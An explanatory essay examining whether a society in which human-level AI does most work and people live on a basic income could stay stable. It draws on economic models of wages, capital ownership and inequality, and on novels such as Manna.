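# Human-Level AI Without Superintelligence: Could a Society Living on Basic Income Be Stable?

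## The scenario and what it would mean for it to be stable

Human-level AI without superintelligence is a possible future in which AI can do nearly all paid work about as well as a capable person, no AI far exceeds human ability, and most people live on a basic income. The question is whether such a society could last or would turn into something else.

One household in this scenario has two parents, two children and no jobs. Each month the state pays each of the four a fixed sum, regardless of what they earn, own or do. They use it to rent a flat, buy food and clothes, and save a little. One parent pays for small luxuries by giving piano lessons to pupils who prefer a human teacher. The firm that built the flat has owners and perhaps a few human directors, but AI systems drew the plans and keep the accounts, and robots poured the concrete. The rent becomes profit, and the state funds the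 family's basic income by taxing part of that profit or owning part of the firm.

The AI in this scenario does the work of skilled staff, such as writing software, driving lorries, diagnosing illnesses and carrying out competent scientific research. It also has roughly the same limits as skilled staff. No system can cure ageing in a few months or design a machine that the best engineers could never understand. People still fall ill, and land in cities is still scarce.

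*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work about as well as a capable human, including physical work by robots unless stated otherwise. *Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans and human organisations in nearly every domain. *Full automation* means that machines can do every task needed for production, even if people still do some of them, such as teaching piano. Wages may depend on the difference between "nearly all" in the definition of AGI and "every" in the definition of full automation. A *universal basic income* (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test or work requirement. *Technological maturity* means that a civilisation has attained nearly every capability that physics permits. The scenario falls far short of technological maturity, because a society could automate all of today's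 work and still have most possible inventions ahead of it.

### A million copies at fifty times human speed

The line between AGI and superintelligence is harder to draw when a system runs as many fast copies than when one machine is compared with one person. Suppose a firm owns a system exactly as able as a capable professional and runs a million copies of it, each thinking fifty times as fast as a human. Each copy does a year's thinking in just over seven days, and together they do fifty million person-years of thinking every calendar year, or more if a person-year excludes sleep.

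In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. His definitions are given in the reference entries *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains this last form as the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice.

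The example rules out superintelligence of quality for the firm's copies, but whether they have superintelligence of speed is arguable. They run fifty times faster than humans, which is far below the speeds in Bostrom's own illustrations, which the blog post *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes. At ten thousand times human speed, an emulated brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Still, most people would call a colleague who finishes a year's work in a week "much faster".

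The collective form of superintelligence is the problem for this scenario. Corporations come closer to it than to the other two forms, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, but Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than present human groups. The firm's million copies therefore have to be compared with the biggest organisations people have built. The largest private employers have around two million staff, few of whom do research. The copies do fifty million person-years of work a year, more than twenty times as much as a staff of that size.

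Such a group could do less than its raw numbers suggest. According to Bostrom, collective intelligence excels at problems that break into parts, which different minds can solve in parallel and check independently. A million minds at ordinary speed cannot speed up a proof in which each step depends on the one before, but a faster mind can. Neither number nor speed helps much with work in the physical world. A fast copy that needs a bacterial culture to grow for a day would wait fifty days by its own clock. Copies of a single system are also likely to share blind spots, so they would be worse at catching one another's mistakes than a million different people would be.

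If these obstacles waste nine-tenths of the effort, five million person-years a year remain, and one owner can direct them all to one purpose. In fields where thinking is the main input, this would probably count as superintelligence under the definition above, which compares AI with human organisations as well as individuals, even though no single copy is smarter than a good professional. The scenario therefore needs limits on the number and speed of copies as well as on their ability.

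Limiting the number of copies is hard to reconcile with automation, which requires a great many of them. A country with thirty million jobs needs about thirty million workers' worth of AI. At fifty times human speed, 600,000 copies would supply the thinking part of that work, or fewer, since they don't sleep. The million fast copies are therefore roughly what a mid-sized economy would need.

There must therefore be a limit on how much of this capacity any one owner can apply to a single problem, such as designing better AI. A million copies working as bookkeepers for thousands of separate firms could all be moved to one research project overnight. An inspector can test ability on a single copy in a laboratory, but to find out how many copies are running and how fast, the inspector has to know what everybody's computers are doing.

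### Five tests and three spans of time

"Stable" here means tending to return to roughly the same arrangement after a shock, over a stated period. Survival alone is weak evidence of stability, since a basic income may have lasted only because it has never been through a recession. If a government cuts the payment by a fifth in a bad year and restores it when revenue recovers, the arrangement has returned to where it was. If each cut makes the next one easier to pass, the arrangement is not stable, even if its early years looked calm.

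There are at least five ways for the society to fail, and so five tests for it to pass:

1. People have enough to live on.
2. The public budget balances.
3. Those in power keep the arrangement.
4. People accept the life it gives them.
5. Technology does not overturn it.

Whether people have enough to live on depends on prices as well as payments, since a generous income is worth little if rents on scarce land rise to absorb it. But each increase in the payment strains the budget of a state that used to rely largely on taxes on work. Power is one of the tests because recipients no longer supply labour that anyone needs, so the payment depends on law, votes, habit or goodwill. Even well-fed people can stop accepting the arrangement because they are bored, have lost standing, or resent whoever owns the machines. Superintelligence is the obvious technological threat to stability, but a cheap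 new weapon might also be enough to end it.

These tests are harder to pass over longer periods. An arrangement with a one per cent chance of collapse each year has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years, a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. For a society to have any real chance of lasting indefinitely, the yearly risk must keep falling, and fast enough that the risks of all future years add up to a finite sum.

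Lasting ten years depends mostly on money and a few elections. People still have savings and skills from their working lives, and the politicians who made the promise may still be in office. After a century, nobody remembers having had a job, and the officials who send out the payments inherited a system they didn't design. If an AI runs at fifty times human speed, it does five thousand years of thinking in that century, which makes "no breakthrough for a century" a far stronger claim. Over an indefinite span, the fifth test probably matters most, because some failures can't be repaired. A government can make up a missed payment, but it may have no way to undo a superintelligence, even if only one is ever built.

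A stable society is not necessarily a good one, so whether the arrangement would last is a separate question from whether anyone should want it. A tyranny that feeds its subjects cheaply and watches them closely does well on the first three tests, and it can last without passing the fourth because people who reject their lives have no way to change them. A good society might also be worth having even if it lasted only thirty years.

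### Where writers have imagined it

Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, described a good and a bad version of this scenario in his 2003 novel *Manna*. The novel is closer to a worked example than to literature. In it, two societies have much the same robots but use them for opposite purposes.

In Brain's America, robots take the jobs and the wealth goes to their owners. People on welfare at first receive a cheque. Then the government decides that giving them choices is unwise and expensive, and moves them into dormitories made of terrafoam, a cheap fired-clay foam, where robots serve the meals. Each person has a windowless room of five feet by ten, and each block holds 76,800 people until bunk beds double the number. The food is acceptable and the robots are polite. If someone walks too far from the building, two robots stop them with an excuse, such as construction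 work or a rabid dog, and anyone who insists on going further wakes up back in bed. Elections continue, but only candidates whom the rich support reach the ballot. Riots are impossible because cameras and microphones cover nearly all public space and the authorities jail people just for discussing a protest.

The novel traces a path that is easy to overlook, though it is not evidence that any of this would happen. A government could move people from cheques to dormitories without a coup, simply because it wants to spend less per head. Once people live in the dormitories, they have lost the means to object. The resulting society looks very stable because it balances its budget and keeps its rulers, even though the narrator spends his year there looking for a way out.

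He gets one because his father once bought him shares in the Australia Project, the novel's other society. Its founder sold a billion shares at $1,000 each, and each person can use only one. About $600 billion of the trillion dollars raised was enough to buy the land, mines, factories and other resources that a billion people needed to support themselves. Every resident receives 1,000 credits a week. Brain puts housing at 100 to 500 credits a week and an outfit of clothes at six, so many people never spend their allowance. The credits ration what is still finite, such as the power available each day. Nobody has to work, but plenty of residents design clothes or do research because they like it. In one case, millions of them pledged credits towards a hotel in orbit, which got the space elevators built.

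The pleasant Australian society watches its members about as closely as the unpleasant American one does. "Nothing is anonymous" is one of its nine founding principles. The system logs every walk to the park, though it also logs anyone who looks up that record. The authorities detain and retrain people who break the rules. The difference between the two societies is that the Australians hold shares in the machines, while the Americans depend on people who do.

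In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) modelled his "egalitarian utopia" on the Australia Project. It is one of the twelve futures that Conn (2017) summarises for the Future of Life Institute in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. It has no superintelligence, and humans are in charge. Robots build whatever people ask for from free designs and recycled material. The government pays everyone a monthly income, partly to stop hoarders from leaving others short, and the income is high enough that hardly anyone tries to earn more. Tegmark's version also abolishes property, whereas the household at the start of this section rents from a firm with owners.

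He thinks it "may be unstable and untenable in the long term", and his reason is the fifth test: technology keeps advancing until it produces superintelligence. He points out that *Manna* never explains why this hasn't already happened, or why humans rather than computers still do the inventing. He finds two routes to superintelligence in the story. Residents connect their brains to a network called Vertebrane, which keeps improving and might become superintelligent. Some of them live almost entirely in virtual reality, and might give up their bodies and then copy their minds into computers. It is unclear what would then stop anyone from enlarging those minds step by step.

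The consultancy Innovation Vista's summary of the book gives a different explanation for the absence of superintelligence, which is that nobody in such a society has an incentive to build it. But in both Brain's and Tegmark's accounts, people invent out of curiosity and for the regard of their peers, and a basic income gives them more time to do so. Those reasons to build superintelligence would remain even without the profit motive. Tegmark discusses a remedy, a superintelligent "Gatekeeper" whose only job is to block any rival, but it abandons the premise that there is no superintelligence.

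Tegmark also objects that the robots seem fairly intelligent and the humans treat them as slaves. This objection is more about whether the society is good than whether it would last. He says much less about the other four tests. In his account, goods are nearly free and the government simply pays.

The same arrangement appears in ordinary arguments about AI and jobs. The usual answer to mass unemployment is that governments will introduce a UBI. People often also expect superintelligence to follow soon afterwards and, if its goals match human ones, make nearly everything abundant. In this scenario, governments introduce the UBI but superintelligence doesn't follow. A basic income needed for only a few years could rely on borrowing and emergency political support. Here it has to support most of the population for as long as AI stays at human level.

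## Whether people would still earn wages

A society has to support most of its people with a basic income only if they can't support themselves by working. Even if AI can do nearly all paid work, what people can earn also depends on what the machines cost to run, how many there are, and whether customers will buy some things only from a person. In two economic models, wages can shrink to almost nothing as a share of national income, but the models seem to differ on whether workers end up poorer.

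### A race between automation and saving

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Adding up figures in a spreadsheet is near the bottom. Walking on two legs over uneven ground is much higher, although people find it easy. People can do all the tasks, but machines can do only those below a cut-off, which rises exponentially, as computing power has done.

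The tasks in this model are so small that a new job is only a new mixture of old tasks. Prompt engineering was a new job, but it consists of reading, judging the result and deciding whether to try again, which people did long before AI. A machine that can do the tasks can therefore do a new job as soon as somebody invents it, so the usual reassurance about automation, that new jobs have always replaced old ones, doesn't apply in this model.

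Production needs every task, and doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Automation therefore pushes wages in two directions. It makes the automated tasks plentiful, which raises the value of the human tasks that go with them. It also crowds the same number of workers into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of each worker's hour. If the stock of machines stays fixed, the first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later, so wages rise and then fall.

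The turning point depends on how much capital there is. Let L be the number of workers and K the stock of capital, measured so that one unit does as much as one worker in any automated task. Labour stays scarce as long as the automated share of tasks is below K/(K + L). With ten units of capital per worker, that is ten-elevenths, or about 91 per cent. Beyond that share there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people do the same work as machines and every worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. In Korinek and Suh's example with this much capital, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks, so workers' pay would give them no warning of the coming fall. From about 83 per cent automation, wages fall by roughly 85 per cent.

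If people save and invest, K grows and labour stays scarce at higher levels of automation, so the turning point comes later. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital grows relative to automation. The table assumes that human work has no upper limit of complexity, so some tasks always remain for people. It applies Korinek and Suh's long-run formulas to the parameters they use in their simulations.

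| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth of wages | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% | 18% |
| More than 18% | None, after a fall to the return on capital | 18% |

The high growth rates are products of simple assumptions and not forecasts. The pattern matters more: faster automation helps workers up to a point, then helps them less, and finally ruins them. At 12 or 15 per cent a year, wages rise for ever but output rises faster, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. (The proposition in the paper has the share tending to one here, which must be a slip, since wages that grow more slowly than output can't absorb all of it.)

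If human abilities have an upper limit, as the brain's finite computing power suggests, machines eventually pass it and no amount of saving can keep wages from falling. More capital raises wages only while some tasks still require people. Once machines can do every task, adding a machine has the same effect as adding a worker. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 units to 0.5, and stays there while output grows by 18 per cent a year.

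Wages also fall before every task is automated. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation in five years and in 20, the range AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the five-year version, wages collapse after about three years. In another simulation, AI quickly automates much of the work but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek writes that the outcome depends on how complex human tasks are and how fast AI progresses.

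That recovery could happen even if AI did "nearly all" work, but not if it did all of it. A society could therefore introduce a basic income during the collapse and find a decade later that many people can earn a living again.

### What it costs to replace a worker

In *We Won't be Missed*, Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI arrives and that compute then grows without limit. Either people or compute can do any piece of work. Each piece takes a certain amount of compute, and the supply is finite at any given time, so it has to be divided among different kinds of work.

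He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. If its quantity stays fixed while the economy expands, its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, sheltering people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed without holding the economy back or becoming ever more expensive. He suggests crafts, hospitality, literature and, with some self-mockery, academic economics as examples. As compute grows, machines come to do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, while people alone may still do some supplementary work.

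Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo says only that much of today's work may never be automated. Firms would leave such work to people because so many are available to do it that their pay is too low to justify spending compute on replacing them.

A worker's hourly wage can't exceed the cost of the compute needed to do an hour of that person's work, because the employer would rent the compute instead. Workers move to whichever of their tasks would take the most compute to automate, so that task sets their maximum wage.

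Restrepo cites estimates that the human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs roughly 10¹⁵ a second at the precision usual in AI work. If an AI worker needs as much computing as a brain, it needs between ten and a thousand of these chips. An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

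| Operations per second | H100 chips | Ceiling per hour now | After one halving | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10 | $29.50 | $14.75 | $7.38 | $3.69 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | $295 | $147.50 | $73.75 | $36.88 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | $2,950 | $1,475 | $737.50 | $368.75 |

Average pay in the American private sector was $38.10 an hour in November 2026. The ceiling is already below that on the lowest estimate, and would fall to it after three halvings on the middle estimate and seven on the highest. The estimates of the brain's computing differ by a factor of a hundred, so the choice of estimate matters far more than this week's chip price. The brain may also be a poor guide to how much computing a job requires. A calculator does sums with a tiny fraction of the computing that a person uses, while an inefficient AI program might need much more than a brain to do a plumber's job,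 and the employer would also have to pay for a robot.

The halvings are hypothetical, and chip rents rose in 2026. H100s cost 35 per cent more to rent than in January, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Better software also lowers the ceiling, because the same work needs fewer chips, but it gives firms more uses for chips, which can raise rents.

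Whether people still earn wages also depends on how many AI workers the existing chips could run. Restrepo puts the world's total capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, citing an estimate from 2023. That is enough to run the equivalent of 100,000 brains on the lowest estimate of the computing a brain requires, and 1,000 on the highest. Even on the lowest estimate, a country with thirty million jobs would need 300 times that capacity to fill them all with AI. Capacity has grown since 2023, but AI able to do every job could exist for years before there was enough hardware to do most of them, and people would go on earning wages in the meantime.

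In Restrepo's model, the real price of compute eventually settles at a positive level, so the ceiling on wages stops falling and wages level off. The quantity of compute keeps growing, however. Once machines supply 99 times the compute needed to do people's work, labour can't receive more than 1 per cent of income, and its share keeps falling as compute grows.

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. If output rises to 1,000 and wages rise to 90, labour's share drops from 60 to 9 per cent, but the average worker earns 50 per cent more. Most of the new income would go to whoever owned the machines, and workers might feel left behind, but they wouldn't need a basic income to meet their basic needs.

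### Poorer than whom?

Restrepo goes further and proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced everything as people did before, they would earn their old wages. If those were higher than their wages in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the old wages can't have been higher.

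Workers in Korinek and Suh's model lose nearly two-thirds of their pay. This seems to contradict Restrepo's result mostly because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no compute, and labour is its only scarce input. Korinek and Suh's economy starts out full of machines that still depend on workers. Their formulas give the same wage with no automation as with full automation. Wages rise above that level in between, while plentiful capital depends on scarce labour, and fall back to it when capital can produce without workers.

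People today could still lose income. Under Restrepo's theorem, they would earn at least as much as a person in an economy without compute, but that could be much less than their present salary. Moving to the zone wouldn't help, because they would need their machines there to earn their old wages. On Korinek and Suh's parameters, a unit of capital earns about 0.16 at the start and 0.5 after full automation. Workers in the zone would therefore pay about three times as much for their tools, because the owners could earn that higher return by using the same capital without them.

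In Restrepo's model, the path of wages also depends on whether software or hardware arrives first. If the software for every job arrives while hardware is still rare, total wages rise gradually as hardware accumulates. If hardware is already plentiful and software is the obstacle, workers with a skill that machines still lack earn a large premium, which they lose as soon as software can do their last protected task. Total wages can also drop suddenly in this second case, which resembles the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model.

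Land and other resources in fixed supply make workers worse off in both models. Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can produce and that receives a tenth of all income. Wages then peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though machines can never do some tasks. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails in this case, because the people in his zone would have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. He replies that AI would also help to supply more of both, and that wages and land rents together would still rise. Workers who own land would benefit from higher rents, but those who rent their homes would have to pay them.

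Technical progress could raise wages again. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals the general productivity of the economy, so the two rise together. If productivity grew at 2 per cent a year, a wage that had fallen from 1.4 to 0.5 would take about 52 years to recover. At 5 per cent it would take about 21. Human-level AI working on research might bring about the faster recovery, provided that land or energy didn't absorb the gains. On this view, wages could eventually recover but stay low for most of a working life.

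### When comparative advantage doesn't pay the rent

A common argument that people will always have work comes from the theory of trade. Even if one country is better at making everything, both countries gain when each makes what it is relatively best at and they trade. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this argument in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* by comparing AGI and humans to humans and ants. The stronger side might still trade with the weaker one, however weak it is, because the stronger side's time has other uses.

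The argument is sound, but it guarantees only that some exchange is worthwhile, and the pay may be tiny. Suppose a machine can make ten chairs or write 100 reports in an hour, and a person can make one chair or write two reports. The person should make chairs, because each chair the person makes takes the time needed for only two reports, while each chair the machine makes takes the time it needs for ten. If the machine rents for $100 an hour, a chair costs $10 to make by machine, so the person can earn up to $10 an hour. If the rent falls to $1, the person can earn at most ten cents an hour, which is too little to live on, even though the person's comparative advantage hasn't changed.

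Restrepo adds that the theory doesn't require complete specialisation. When one partner is very large, it makes both goods and sets their prices, which the small partner has to accept. In his model the stock of AI is the large partner. If only people did some bottleneck work, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and the economy would soon gain by having machines do it too.

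Comparative advantage therefore gives people a living as long as machines are scarce compared with the things people need, as when chips are scarce and food is cheap. If chips become cheap while land remains expensive, a wage could be fair by every test of market competition and still be too low to live on.

### Work that people want from people

The argument so far applies to customers who care only about the product. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that people prefer work made by humans and want the company of other humans, so human work keeps its value even when a machine can do the same thing. The piano pupils in the household described at the start are an example.

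Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive a large enough difference in quality. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI equal to the best in the world knew them perfectly, was available at any hour and never tired. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". In his model, machines can make up for any missing human touch by using more compute, so the preference raises the wage ceiling but doesn't remove it.

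Restrepo is probably right about medicine, where people mainly want to get well. He is less convincing about activities that people value because a human does them. People still watch marathons even though a motorbike is faster than any runner, and a machine that plays the piano better than a friend does isn't a substitute for hearing the friend play. No amount of compute can replace a person in these activities, so his ceiling on wages doesn't apply to them.

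The total wages this work could support depend on what share of their income people would spend on it. In the earlier example, the economy produces 100 and pays 60 in wages. If output grows to 1,000 and buyers spend 10 per cent of that on human work, the wage bill is 100. If they spend 2 per cent, it is 20, a third of what workers had before. Nobody knows which share is closer to what people would spend. People do spend more on restaurants, concerts and private lessons as they get richer, but they have never had to choose between a human and an equally good machine at a small fraction of the price.

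People who want human services also need money to pay for them. If a few owners receive most of the income, they would have to want an enormous amount of human service to employ everyone else, and each owner has limited time to use it. People living on a basic income can hire one another, as the piano pupils do, which gives them more to do and better music. But they still need money from outside the group for food and rent.

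Law and custom could reserve other work for people. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. But the examples are small professions, and Korinek and Suh see two ways even these might erode. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it would be hard to defend letting human judges decide people's freedom. Robot priests might also become so convincing that congregations couldn't tell them from human ones.

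A government could reserve far more work for people than that by slowing automation. Korinek and Suh calculate the pace of automation that makes wages grow fastest. At that pace, the economy loses very little output at first, but eventually it loses almost 100 per cent of what it could have produced. By then, a state that allowed full automation could pay everyone far more than the protected wage out of the extra output, if the state could collect it. The protected wage's one advantage is that workers receive it from employers who need them.

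### Being unable to earn a living, and choosing not to

"Most people stop working" can describe two different societies. In one, work pays too little to live on. In the other, people could live on their wages, but the basic income is high enough that they prefer not to work. The two might look the same from outside, since both have a basic income and few people working.

They differ in what people would earn if the payment stopped. At the middle estimate in the table, after three halvings, the wage ceiling is $36.88 an hour, or about $74,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. Someone who could earn close to that and stays at home is choosing not to work. At the lowest estimate, the same hours would pay at most $7,380 a year, which wouldn't rent a flat in most American cities. People would then have to rely on the payment, although some might still work for company or status.

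The second case is much more dangerous for stability. If a government cuts the payment in a bad year, people who could earn a living go back to work and pay taxes, which helps to restore the budget. People who can't earn a living become destitute, and their only remedy is political. A society might also drift from the first case into the second as skills fade. After forty years without practice, people might no longer be able to do the jobs they had chosen to give up.

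A state could tell which kind of society it was from the remaining workers' wages, adjusted for prices, and the number of people who could do their jobs. The official unemployment rate wouldn't help, because it counts only people who are looking for work and would be zero in a country where everyone lived contentedly on a basic income and nobody wanted a job.

### The labour market at the end of 2026

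None of this has happened yet. American unemployment was 4 per cent in November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*, 2026), down from 4.4 per cent in December 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, close to no change, and hourly pay was 3 per cent higher than a year earlier, before adjusting for inflation.

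The unemployment rate is low partly because about a million fewer people were working or looking for a job than in November 2025. IBTimes UK gives retirement and tighter immigration as possible reasons for the drop, and the figures can't show whether AI contributed.

US employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month through October 2026, up from 9,700 a month in 2025 but below the 166,000 a month of 2023 and 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Construction firms and factories had together added nearly 200,000 jobs since January, partly because of the data centre boom. For now, then, AI is creating work for the people who build data centres. That fits the early part of both models, in which machines are scarce and people are needed to build more.

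An early effect of AI seems most likely among beginners in exposed occupations, but national averages can hide it. A fall in hiring of 23-year-old programmers would barely show in a workforce of 170 million, especially while builders and nurses are in demand. Figures on how many firms use AI don't measure how extensively they use it, because a firm that drafts its letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has replaced its accounts department.

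Even perfect data on current jobs would be little help in predicting how AGI would affect wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for most of the way to full automation, so we would expect good wages in 2026 whether they were going to keep rising or were about to collapse. Pay in occupations where AI can already do the whole job would be a better early sign. If it began to follow the cost of renting chips instead of other workers' pay, Restrepo's ceiling on wages would have started to take effect.

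## Who would receive the income of an automated economy

If wages shrink to a tiny share of national income, nearly all the rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings and land. A family that owns none of these has only what the state gives it. Inequality would depend on who owns the capital when automation arrives, and on whether ownership then spreads or concentrates.

### Why more machines used to raise wages

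A second hammer adds little to a carpenter's output unless there is a second carpenter to use it. Economists call capital and labour *gross complements* if adding capital lowers capital's share of income, and *gross substitutes* if it raises that share. This depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms increase their ratio of machines to workers when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines. Capital and labour are gross complements if the elasticity is below one and gross substitutes if it is above one.

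Suppose 100 workers and 100 machines produce 100 units of output a year, and each worker or machine earns what one more of its kind would add to output. In all three economies below, the workers together receive 50 units and the machine owners receive the other 50. The economies differ only in how K machines and L workers combine to produce output. The table gives each group's total income when the number of machines rises to 200 or 1,000 and the number of workers stays at 100.

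| Machines and workers are | Output | Wages, 200 machines | Owners' income, 200 machines | Wages, 1,000 machines | Owners' income, 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross complements | 2KL/(K + L) | 89 | 44 | 165 | 17 |
| Gross substitutes | (√K + √L)²/4 | 60 | 85 | 104 | 329 |
| Perfect substitutes | (K + L)/2 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 500 |

If machines and workers are gross complements, a tenfold increase in machines cuts owners' income to a third of its old level and more than triples wages. Each owner still gains by adding one machine, but that machine lowers the return on everyone else's. If they are gross substitutes, workers also gain, but owners gain far more. If they are perfect substitutes, workers gain nothing, because nobody has to operate the new machines.

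Most evidence suggests that the past resembled the first row. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent, even though the stock of capital has grown enormously. The share stayed in that range because inventions let each worker use more machines.

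If the economy were fully automated, saving by the rich would still make it bigger but, as in Korinek and Suh's model, would no longer raise anyone else's wages.

### What Americans own

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth keeps concentrating unless a government redistributes it or a shock such as a war destroys it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour were complements, but probably right about the future. They begin with the present distribution of wealth because it would become the distribution of income.

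The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mixture of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

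But people hold different mixtures of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated factory. Trammell and Patel expect such houses to become less important relative to company shares. In Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), however, the economist Tyler Cowen expects good homes in good locations to become extremely valuable.

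Shares are much more concentrated than wealth as a whole. The table applies the 2023 distribution of publicly traded shares to an imaginary country where all income comes from shares and the average household receives $100,000 a year.

| Households, by wealth | Part of all public shares | Yearly income per household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $5.4 million |
| Next 9% | 39% | $433,000 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $15,000 |
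| Poorest 50% | 1% | $2,000 |

Half the households in this very rich country couldn't pay rent without a basic income. If everyone within a group owns the same amount, the Gini coefficient for these four groups is 0.9. The true figure is higher because this calculation leaves out inequality within each group.

Ownership of private start-ups is more concentrated still, and Trammell and Patel expect start-ups to grow fastest in value. They suggest that the Gini for income might settle at about 0.95 after full automation, though this is an informed guess and doesn't come from a model. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. The share figures alone make a Gini below 0.75 hard to believe unless the state redistributes.

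### What unequal saving and returns add

The figure of 0.95 assumes that everyone saves the same fraction of income and earns the same return. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument for equal returns, which is that everyone could consult equally good AI investment advisers. Every fortune would then grow at the same rate, so each family would keep roughly the same relative position even if the economy grew enormously.

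Trammell and Patel expect the rich to pull further ahead, because the rich have historically saved more of their income and earned higher returns on their savings. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. He argued that this was because they could afford better managers and had more investments to choose from.

Small differences in returns or saving rates compound over time. In the next table, the richest 1 per cent begin with 54 per cent of all capital. Everyone else earns 10 per cent a year on their capital and saves 40 per cent of that income. There are no taxes, wages or basic income, and the rates are illustrative.

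| The richest 1% | Their part of all capital after 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Save and earn the same as others | 54% | 54% |
| Earn 12% | 63% | 72% |
| Save 80% of income | 89% | 98% |
| Do both | 94% | 99.6% |

The saving gap matters much more than the return gap at these rates. Nobody gets poorer, and the other 99 per cent have seven times as much capital after 50 years in every row. But a household that begins with no capital still has none, because each household's capital grows in proportion to what it started with.

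The higher returns could come from firms that ordinary people can't invest in. In the United States, privately held firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. A firm whose value lies in secret technology is hard for outsiders to value, and publishing the details would help its rivals. Big investors can pay to inspect the firm properly, so they offer more for its stock than the public would. If a few people own nearly everything, firms also have less reason to go public, since the public has little money to invest. AI might reverse the trend by making secretive firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool. Small investors might then get the same returns as large ones, but it is hard to see why they would get higher returns.

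Other forces that now break up fortunes would weaken. Founders and early employees of new firms take some of the biggest gains away from established investors, but they couldn't if an AI that somebody already owned founded the firms instead. Young people now build capital by saving part of their wages. Without wages, a family whose grandparents spent everything would have no way to rebuild its wealth. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) finds that, well before full automation, automation raises the return on wealth and can leave wages stagnant, so people at the bottom fall behind while fortunes grow.

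### Would labour's share really go to zero?

This account holds only if nearly all income goes to capital, and capital's share might stop rising well before that. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could make it easy to substitute machines for workers. But people add machines only while the return covers depreciation and pays savers for waiting. AI hardware becomes obsolete quickly. If it loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want another 3 per cent, a machine has to earn 33 per cent of its value each year, however many machines already exist.

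The gross-substitutes economy in the first table illustrates his point, assuming a machine costs one unit of output. At first each machine earns 50 per cent a year. With 1,000 machines, each earns just under 33 per cent, so people stop adding them at about that number. Owners then receive 76 per cent of income and workers receive 24 per cent. The return never falls below 25 per cent, so if machines lasted longer and savers needed a return of only 20 per cent, capital would grow without end and labour's share would shrink towards zero.

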